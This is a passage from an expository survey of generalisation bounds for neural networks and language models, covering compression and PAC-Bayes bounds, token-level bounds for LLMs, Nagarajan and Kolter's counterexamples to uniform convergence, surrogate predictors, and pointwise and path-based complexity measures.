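The bounds that give informative numbers for large networks return to the finite-class argument, with one change. Suppose each function f in a class has a description of C(f) bits, in a code fixed before seeing the data, and no description is the beginning of another. By Kraft's inequality, the sum of 2^(−C(f)) over all functions is then at most 1. The union bound can therefore give each f its own share of the failure probability, δ · 2^(−C(f)), instead of dividing δ equally. Applying Hoeffding's inequality to each function with its own share shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every f satisfies

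R(f) ≤ R̂(f) + √( (C(f) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n) ).

The bound now depends on the length of the trained network's description instead of the size of the class. With 60,000 images, the last term falls below 1 only if the description of the 784-100-100-1 network is shorter than about 173,000 bits, or two bits per parameter. The term falls to 0.1 at about 1,700 bits, or one bit for every 50 parameters.

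A related method, PAC-Bayes, applies to stochastic networks, which draw their weights at random from a distribution Q. The bound then uses the divergence of Q from a distribution P, chosen before training, in place of C(f) ln 2. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) reviews what such bounds cover. In 2017, Dziugaite and Daniel Roy obtained a non-vacuous bound for a stochastic three-layer network on MNIST by choosing Q to minimise the bound. Wenda Zhou and colleagues later obtained non-vacuous bounds for compressed, stochastic versions of two convolutional networks: LeNet-5, which is small, and MobileNet, which was trained on the 1.2 million images of ImageNet. Neither result covers the ordinary network that training produced.

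### Language models

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) gave the first non-vacuous bounds for language models in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*. They treated whole documents as the examples because successive tokens are not independent. The usual loss, the number of bits needed to encode the next token, has no upper limit, so they mixed the model's predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. Every token then has a probability of at least α/V, where V is the vocabulary size, so the loss cannot exceed log₂(V/α).

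They also needed very short descriptions. Their method, SubLoRA, starts from random weights that a seed can reproduce and restricts each trained change to a product of two thin matrices. A fixed random projection generates the entries of these matrices from a much shorter vector, so only that vector needs encoding. For GPT-2 with 124 million parameters, the resulting bound is 12.12 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for uniform guessing.

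Compression makes the model much worse. The SubLoRA model's loss on held-out text is 10.53 bits, compared with 4.35 for the same architecture trained normally, and it often writes ungrammatical text. The bound for the normally trained model is 70.76 bits, which is vacuous. Larger SubLoRA models, with up to 849 million parameters, have slightly better bounds than the smallest.

These bounds also pass a version of the random-label test. When the researchers shuffled the tokens within each sequence, the bounds got worse, and the bound on the error of the model's first guess became vacuous. The bounds therefore depend on structure in the data that the model can exploit.

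Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, raised n from the number of documents to the number of tokens. They used Azuma's inequality, which extends Hoeffding's to sequences where each term may depend on those before it. The larger n allows a longer description of the model, so rounding the weights of an existing model compresses it enough. The table compares the two approaches. "First-guess error" is the share of tokens for which the model's most probable token is wrong.

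| Model the bound covers | Bits per token | First-guess error | Contexts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M, trained with SubLoRA | 12.12 | 96.4% | new documents |
| GPT-2, 124M, quantised after training | 7.61 | 74.8% | those in the data |
| LLaMA2-7B, 2-bit weights | 4.28 | 47.5% | those in the data |
| LLaMA2-13B, 2-bit weights | 4.51 | 47.9% | those in the data |
| LLaMA2-70B, 2-bit weights | 6.39 | 58.3% | those in the data |

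The bounds for the LLaMA2 models use 1.2 trillion tokens, and uniform guessing would give 14.97 bits per token. If each weight takes exactly two bits, describing the weights adds about 0.06 to the bound on the first-guess error for the 7-billion-parameter model and about 0.20 for the 70-billion-parameter model. This difference explains why the larger model has the weaker guarantee.

As the last column of the table indicates, a token-level bound applies only to the contexts that occur in the data, not to new documents with new contexts. It averages the expected loss over those contexts, as if only the next token were drawn again. Lotfi and colleagues respond that many different tokens can follow most contexts, so memorising the data would not be enough to achieve a low bound. For comparison, they computed the same kind of bound for Markov chains, which predict each token from a few preceding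 ones. The best bound for a chain was 10.5 bits, against 7.6 for GPT-2 on the same text.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, tightened the token-level bound with an inequality that uses the variance of the loss. Let n be the number of tokens and b the number of bits per parameter. The model's description length per token is then about C = (W/n) · b ln 2 nats (a nat is 1.44 bits). The inequality reduces the bound's leading term from order √C · ln V to C ln V. In their worked example, with 20 tokens per parameter, b = 3 and V = 50,000, the bound exceeds the training loss by about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, and uniform guessing gives a loss of about 11.

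The bound was evaluated on the Pythia family of open models, at checkpoints with about 20 tokens per parameter. It applies to smoothed versions of the models with 4-bit weights. The largest model, with 12 billion parameters, was left out because it failed to quantise properly. The bound improved with model size, although the ratio of parameters to tokens stayed fixed, because the loss varied less in larger models and rounding the weights degraded them less. The leading term did not shrink, since b, the number of bits per weight, was fixed at 4.

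Describing a network without listing its weights can remove this obstacle. In *Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026), a student model generates candidate batches of text from its own distribution, using a random seed shared with the decoder. A teacher trained on real data selects one batch, the student trains on it, and the code records only that batch's position in the list of candidates. The closer the student's distribution is to the teacher's, the fewer bits this takes. The total code length is roughly the sum of the divergences between teacher and student over all training steps, regardless of the number of parameters.

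For models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, the code takes about one bit per parameter, and less as the models grow. In the worked example above, using one bit instead of three would cut the leading term to a third. The resulting bounds are the tightest so far for models of this kind with up to billions of parameters. They are tighter than the bounds that a hypothetical 4-bit rounding with no loss of accuracy would give. Producing the code would take time exponential in the divergence, but the bound depends only on the code's length. The bound applies only to the student model, not to the teacher.

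The code length also reflects how training proceeded, unlike a count of stored bits. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the code length grew faster than the training loss fell, so the bound was best after about one pass through the data.

Different weights can also compute the same function, and a code for weights uses extra bits to distinguish them. Eamaz and Soltanalian (2026), in *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models*, instead add up the prior probabilities of all implementations that have the same loss on every input. If three implementations have probability 1/3 each and two of them behave identically, the description length of that behaviour falls from ln 3 to ln(3/2) nats, a saving of one bit. An implementation here includes the rules for rounding activations and cached values as well as the stored weights, so the bound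 covers the complete quantised model as deployed. Their bounds for complete language models are non-vacuous and tighter than those from compressing the weights. Where they find the equivalent implementations by examining data, they need fresh inputs to check that the behaviour is the same, and the saving must outweigh the penalty for that check.

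## Whether uniform convergence can explain generalisation

Most of the bounds computed so far for trained networks are far too large, and some grow with the sample size. One possible explanation is that the known proofs are wasteful or use too large a class, in which case a better proof or a smaller class would help. The other is that neither would help for some learners, because uniform convergence fails on every class that contains the functions they produce. Nagarajan and Kolter proved the second explanation correct in a few settings.

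### The smallest class a bound can use

The obvious way to shrink H is to remove functions that training never selects. Norm-based bounds do this roughly, by keeping only networks with small weights. Nagarajan and Kolter take the idea as far as possible. They fix a training algorithm and a distribution, and consider collections of samples with total probability at least 1 − δ. For each collection, they keep only the functions that the algorithm outputs on its samples, and take the largest value of |R(f) − R̂(f)| over those functions and all samples in the collection. They then choose the collection that makes this value smallest.

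No two-sided uniform convergence bound for this algorithm and distribution can be smaller than the result, because removing more functions would exclude some that training produces too often for a guarantee at level δ. A two-sided bound limits how far the training error can lie above or below the expected error.

The definition pairs every function with every sample in the collection, including samples on which the algorithm would have output a different function. A function trained on one sample can do well on new data and still fail badly on another particular sample. The collection may omit a share δ of all samples, but it must omit the same samples for every function, so it cannot leave out a different bad sample for each.

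### A linear classifier with many noise coordinates

Theorem 3.1 of Nagarajan and Kolter applies this to a linear classifier. The label y is −1 or 1 with equal probability. Each input has a few signal coordinates and m noise coordinates. The signal coordinates equal 2yu, where u is a fixed vector of length 1/√n. The noise coordinates form a Gaussian vector z with variance 32/m in each coordinate. The signal determines the label, and the noise is independent of it.

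The classifier labels an input by the sign of a weighted sum f(x). Training starts from zero weights and takes one gradient step of size 1 on each example to increase y·f(x). The signal weights become 2nu, which points in the right direction, and the noise weights become Σ y_i z_i, the sum of the sample's noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

Suppose n = 1,000 and m = 1,000,000. On a training example, y·f(x) has three parts. The signal contributes 4. The example's own noise vector is one of the terms in the noise weights, so it contributes its squared length, about 32. The other 999 noise vectors contribute a random amount with a standard deviation of about 1. The total is close to 36, so the classifier makes no training errors. On a new example, the signal still contributes 4 but the noise contributes only the random amount, so the classifier errs on about 4 new examples in 100,000.

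Reversing the sign of every noise vector in the training sample, while leaving the signals and labels alone, changes the contribution of 32 to −32. Then y·f(x) is about −28, and the classifier gets every example wrong. Yet the reversed sample is exactly as likely as the original, because a Gaussian vector and its negative have the same distribution.

The theorem follows from a union bound. Let S be a random sample and S′ its reversed version. Each lies outside the chosen collection with probability at most δ. With probability at most 5δ/3, the classifier trained on S has an expected error above ε or gets some example in S′ right. For δ up to 1/4, these probabilities sum to less than 1, so for some S none of these events occurs. Both S and S′ then belong to the collection, and the classifier trained on S has an expected error of at most ε but an error of 1 on S′. Every two-sided bound is therefore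 at least 1 − ε, although the true generalisation gap is at most ε.

The formal statement requires m to be at least a constant times both n ln(n/δ) and n ln(1/ε). It also covers the ramp loss for margins γ up to 1. Every classifier in the reduced class may have an expected error below ε, so the failure does not come from bad functions that a more careful analysis could exclude.

A standard norm bound does not shrink here as the sample size n grows. The weight vector has length 6√n, the inputs have length about 5.7 and the training margin is about 36, so twice the Rademacher complexity bound is 2 × 6√n × 5.7/(36√n), or about 1.9, for every n.

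### Two spheres in 1,000 dimensions

The linear example has far more noise coordinates than training examples, and its distribution changes with n. Nagarajan and Kolter therefore also trained a ReLU network on a fixed distribution without separate noise coordinates. The inputs have 1,000 coordinates. One class is distributed uniformly on a sphere of radius 1 and the other on a concentric sphere of radius 1.1. The network had one hidden layer of 100,000 units, and they stopped training by the same rule as in their MNIST experiments.

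As the sample grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 examples, the test error fell roughly as n^(−0.5). The bad dataset consists of every training point moved straight onto the other sphere, with its label switched. This dataset again has the same distribution as the training set, yet the network misclassified all of it, even with about 60,000 points. Plots of the decision boundary suggest that this happens because the boundary bends away near a training point, so the nearest point on the other sphere falls on the wrong side. Near random test points, the boundary usually runs between the spheres.

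The training here is standard, but the misclassification has only been observed, not proved. A proof exists for a third example, an infinitely wide network with exponential activations and a frozen hidden layer. From these cases, Nagarajan and Kolter conjecture that stochastic gradient descent generally finds functions that are simple on a large scale but have many tiny fluctuations where the training data fell. These fluctuations hardly affect predictions on new data but cause uniform convergence to fail.

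### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem and the experiment concern constructed tasks, and nobody has built a comparable bad dataset for natural images. They also cover only two-sided bounds, but nearly all existing techniques give bounds of this kind, and Nagarajan and Kolter show that PAC-Bayes bounds fail in the same way. They leave open whether uniform convergence works when training includes explicit regularisation such as weight decay.

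In his thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), Nagarajan claims only that uniform convergence fails in "some example overparameterized settings". Later descriptions of the result are often broader. In *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* (2026), Leroux, Marcus and Roger write that any uniform bound over a fixed set must be vacuous in deep learning, because such sets contain networks that memorise noise. No theorem proves this, and their reason differs from the one in Nagarajan's proof, where every function in the class can have a small expected error. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) also cites the result as an argument about deep learning as a whole.

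The compression bounds for language models are consistent with the theorem. They apply to compressed models, and compression may remove the fluctuations. In the linear example, setting the noise weights to zero leaves a classifier with few parameters, for which uniform convergence works well.

### Surrogate predictors

That simplified classifier suggests a way to use uniform convergence without applying it to the trained function. Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy (2019), in *In Defense of Uniform Convergence*, introduce a surrogate g that stays close to the trained function f̂, and split the generalisation gap into three parts:

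R(f̂) − R̂(f̂) = [R(f̂) − R(g)] + [R(g) − R̂(g)] + [R̂(g) − R̂(f̂)].

Uniform convergence over the class of possible surrogates bounds the middle part, but the other two need separate arguments. In the linear example, g is the trained classifier without its noise weights. It makes no errors on any data, so the last two parts are zero and the gap equals R(f̂). A direct calculation with Gaussian variables bounds R(f̂) by ε.

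Negrea and colleagues point out that the surrogates resemble the centres of a cover at a single scale. However, a cover must approximate every function in the class to within a radius that shrinks as n grows, whereas a surrogate only has to approximate the function that training produced, and the approximation error need not vanish. In one of their examples, a linear predictor fits noisy labels exactly, and the surrogate is the predictor that the same method would find from noiseless labels. The surrogate's training error on the noisy labels tends to the noise variance, σ², which is also the lowest expected squared error any predictor can achieve.

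A more artificial example shows that the surrogate may have to discard very little information. Inputs are random strings of 40 bits, and the label depends on whether most of the bits are ones. The learned classifier is correct on every string except the opposites of its training inputs, which are those inputs with every bit flipped. With n = 10,000 training inputs, its expected error is at most 10^(−8), but for almost any training set it misclassifies every string in the opposite set, so two-sided uniform convergence fails.

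To build the surrogate, Negrea and colleagues discard the first j bits of each training input and redraw them at random whenever the classifier makes a prediction. This leaves the average expected error unchanged, but the surrogate almost never errs on the opposite dataset. Their bound on the average gap is 0.071 for j = 20 and about 0.00005 for j = 30.

The construction shows that uniform convergence can help prove that a learner generalises, even when the learner itself fails uniform convergence. It is not yet a method for networks, because the majority classifier has the correct rule built in and the surrogate for regression requires analysing labels that nobody observes. A poor choice of surrogate can also make the argument circular. If g is a random draw from all the functions that training might have produced, the middle part is zero on average, but the last part equals the gap we wanted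 to bound.

### One-sided bounds and functions that fit the data

A guarantee for a trained network only has to rule out an expected error far above the training error. With the bad datasets, the gap is in the opposite direction, since a function with low expected error has high error on the sample. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro note in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (2020) that this is not a problem for a one-sided bound.

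No argument of this type can rule out one-sided bounds. If an algorithm's output has an expected error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ, the outputs that meet this limit form a class. Training error is never negative, so R(f) − R̂(f) is at most ε throughout the class. But defining this class requires already knowing that the algorithm generalises, so the bound does not explain why it does. It is more useful to ask whether a class defined without that knowledge, for example by a limit on the norm, gives a small one-sided bound.

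Zhou and colleagues study this question in linear regression. The label is a linear function of a few signal features plus noise of variance σ². The inputs also contain a very large number of weak "junk" features, with total expected squared length λ, where λ grows more slowly than the sample size n. Gradient descent started from zero reaches the shortest weight vector that fits the training labels exactly. The expected squared error of this vector tends to σ², the best possible value, even though it fits the noise in every label.

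A bound on the norm alone cannot explain why the solution generalises. The solution's squared norm grows like σ²n/λ, while the error in estimating the features' covariances from the sample shrinks only like √(λ/n). Their product grows without limit, and so does the largest gap between training and test error among weight vectors whose norm is at most the solution's. Zhou and colleagues proved this for two-sided bounds and conjectured it for one-sided ones. Ebtekar and colleagues have since proved the conjecture whenever there is at least one signal feature.

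Two-sided bounds still fail when the class contains only the algorithm's own outputs. Suppose there are no signal features, and the algorithm trains on the sample with every junk feature negated. The resulting predictor outputs −y_i wherever the original label is y_i, so its average squared error on the original sample is about 4σ². Its expected error is close to σ², so the gap is about 3σ². Because the learner's training error is zero, a proof that it reaches the best possible error needs a bound of σ² on the gap.

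A uniform bound does work if it covers only weight vectors that fit the sample exactly and have a small norm. Neither condition is enough by itself. Requiring an exact fit also removes the problem posed by the linear classifier's bad dataset, since the classifier does not fit the reversed sample. Among exact fits whose norm is at most α times the minimum, the worst expected error tends to α²σ². A solution with a norm 10% above the minimum thus has an expected error of at most 1.21σ² in the limit.

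The restriction to networks without training errors is old, and the faster finite-class bound uses it too. But here the constants must be exact, because a bound of 2σ² would not show that the learner succeeds. An earlier general theorem of the same form has a factor of 200,000 ln³(n) where Zhou and colleagues need 1. Their proof relies on Gaussian features and squared loss, and nobody has a comparably sharp result for deep networks.

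### When any bound can be tight

The replies so far are attempts to find better bounds for particular learners. Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, ask whether one formula could be accurate for all learners. The formula may use the training sample, the trained function and the class in any way, and need not come from uniform convergence. They prove that if the class has a large VC dimension d and the sample size n is at most d/2, every such formula is wrong by about 1/8 or more in many cases.

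The proof compares two learners on d points that the class shatters. The labels come from a function chosen at random from those that label these points. One learner ignores the sample and always outputs a fixed function, which happens to be the correct one, so its expected error is 0. The other outputs a random function that fits the sample. As in the earlier lower bound for samples of at most d/2 examples, its expected error is about 1/4 or more. In both cases, the formula is given a random function and a sample that the function fits. Nothing in these inputs distinguishes the two learners, so the formula cannot be accurate for both.

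The shattered points can be ordinary data. Gastpar and colleagues give the example of a uniform distribution over a set of natural images, with a sample half the size of the set and no assumption about how images relate to labels.

If the formula may also depend on the training algorithm, it can be accurate for some algorithms, such as one that always outputs the same function. But there is a trade-off between learning well and being able to tell that one has. A parity function returns whether a chosen subset of the input bits contains an odd number of ones, and any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs. Suppose an algorithm prefers a particular family of parities and returns a member of it whenever one fits the sample. If the family is large enough, a member will often fit labels produced by a parity outside it. The algorithm is then wrong on half of all new inputs,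 and this error cannot be detected from the sample. For any algorithm with a linear bias of this kind, no formula can estimate the error to within 0.25 on every distribution while keeping the probability of failure below 0.14. With 11 labels instead of two, no formula can estimate it to within 0.45 while keeping that probability below 0.4.

These results partly explain why large comparisons of complexity measures found none that was reliably accurate. They do not show that a given bound is loose for a given network on natural data. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge that a bound may not need to be tight for every distribution, and they recommend that new bounds state the distributions or algorithms for which they are meant to be tight. The results do not apply to estimates from a held-out test set, because those use data that the bound's formula does not.

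### Covers of the weights that training visits

Work from 2026 continues to use covers, but of sets that depend on the sample. Leroux and colleagues survey bounds over the weights that training passes through on the actual training set. Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1 and change by at most ρ times the distance between two weight vectors. Let N(ε) be the number of balls of radius ε needed to cover the path of training. With probability at least 1 − δ, every point w on the path satisfies

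R(w) − R̂(w) ≤ 2ρε + 2√( 2 ln N(ε)/n ) + 3√( (I + ln(1/δ))/(2n) ),

where I measures how strongly the path depends on the sample.

The cover now adds little to the bound. A path of a million steps needs at most a million balls, so for n = 50,000 the second term is at most 0.047, whatever the number of weights. The difficulty is now in I. The last term stays below 0.1 only if I is at most about 111 nats, or 160 bits, for a path computed from 50,000 examples. Leroux and colleagues describe I as essentially intractable for the optimisers people use.

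Some of the bounds they survey replace the covering number with finer descriptions of the path. One adds up powers of the edge lengths in the shortest tree connecting the path's points, so tightly clustered steps contribute little. Others, by Mario Tuci and colleagues, remove the term I by assuming stability, meaning that replacing J training examples changes the losses on the visited set by at most βJ. The resulting bound is proportional to β^(1/3), so even if β is as small as 1/n, the bound falls only like n^(−1/3). *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) applies the same assumption to the optimiser's random attractor, the set that training approaches in the long run.

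### Complexity at the trained network

Another approach keeps the whole class but gives each function its own complexity. Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, fix a probability distribution π over functions before seeing the data. The pointwise dimension of f at scale ε is ln(1/π(B)), where B is the set of functions within ε of f. For losses between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap of every f is at most a constant times

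ε + √( ln(1/π(B))/n ) + √( ln(2 ln(2n)/δ)/n ),

and one may choose ε separately for each f.

Covering numbers are the worst case of this measure. If π gives equal weight to the N centres of an ε-cover, every B contains at least one centre, so the pointwise dimension is at most ln N. Description-length bounds are another special case, in which B contains only f itself. Including f's neighbours in B lets the bound handle real-valued weights without rounding them.

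The distance that defines B can be the difference between two functions' generalisation gaps on the observed sample. This choice avoids the counterexample of Nagarajan and Kolter. Suppose π draws the signal weights in a random direction and sets the noise weights to zero. Half of these classifiers are always correct, and their gaps differ from that of the trained classifier by at most ε, so the trained classifier has pointwise dimension at most ln 2. On the reversed sample, its distance from those same classifiers would be almost 1. But checking that the distance is small requires knowing the trained classifier's expected error, which the bound was supposed to provide.

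For networks, Li and Xu use a larger distance that they can analyse through the features, the values that each layer receives on the data. Up to constants and logarithms, and with some simplifications, their bound on the gap is

√( (1/n) Σ (h_i + h_(i−1)) r_i ),

where h_i is the width of layer i, h_0 is the number of inputs, and r_i is the effective rank of the features entering layer i. This rank is roughly the number of directions in which the features vary appreciably. For the 784-100-100-1 network and 60,000 images, full rank would give about 3.5. If the effective ranks were 20, 10 and 10, the result would be about 0.59.

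The proof again uses a cover, because π must not depend on the trained weights, although the important directions do. Li and Xu therefore cover the set of all subspaces that these directions could span, and show that this adds no more to the bound, in order of magnitude, than the complexity within a single subspace. In their experiments the measure fell as networks grew, and most layers of a residual network trained on CIFAR10 had an effective rank near zero. The general theorem uses features on new data as well as on the sample. The bound can be computed from the sample alone only if the two sets of features agree closely enough, and Li and Xu leave open the question of when they do.

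### Why a small class fits natural data

Even a perfect bound on the gap would not fully explain generalisation, because it would not guarantee a low training error. The lines and cubics modulo 19 illustrated this. Ebtekar and colleagues generalise the point by showing that shifting the whole class does not change the measures of its size.

Adding a fixed function g to every member of H does not change the Rademacher complexity. It adds (1/n) Σ s_i g(x_i) to every function's correlation with the random signs, and this term is the same for all functions and averages to zero. For classifiers, reversing every function's output wherever any fixed labelling of the inputs is 1 does not change the growth function or the VC dimension, because different labellings of a sample remain different.

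Suppose the fixed labelling comes from fair coin flips, one for each possible image. Applying it to the 1,000-weight network with 32-bit weights gives a shifted class with the same finite-class bound of 0.105 at a million examples. To fit photographs of cats, a function in the shifted class would have to match labels that amount to coin flips, so by the finite-class bound its training error would almost certainly be at least 39%. The theory of class size gives no reason to prefer the original network to the shifted one.

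By the same reasoning, norm-based bounds do not imply that functions with small weights are easier to learn, although they are often read that way. For linear functions, moving the whole set of allowed weight vectors away from zero leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged, so the complexity depends on the set's radius rather than its distance from the origin.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that trusting small weights and standard architectures because they worked on earlier problems is itself a prediction from past cases to new ones. If every sequence of problems is equally plausible, the solved problems give no evidence about the next one. They propose preferring functions that a short program can compute, given all the information the learner already has. The ideal version of this rule is not computable, and they call the evidence that current AI systems approximate it preliminary.

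The objection matters more for predicting whether an architecture will work on a new task than for guaranteeing the performance of a finished network. Once a network is trained, its training error is known, and a small bound on the gap limits its expected error without any assumption about why it fit the data well. In compression bounds, the same assumption enters through the choice of code, which is fixed before training. The bounds hold for every code, but they are small only if the code happens to give short descriptions to functions that fit the data.
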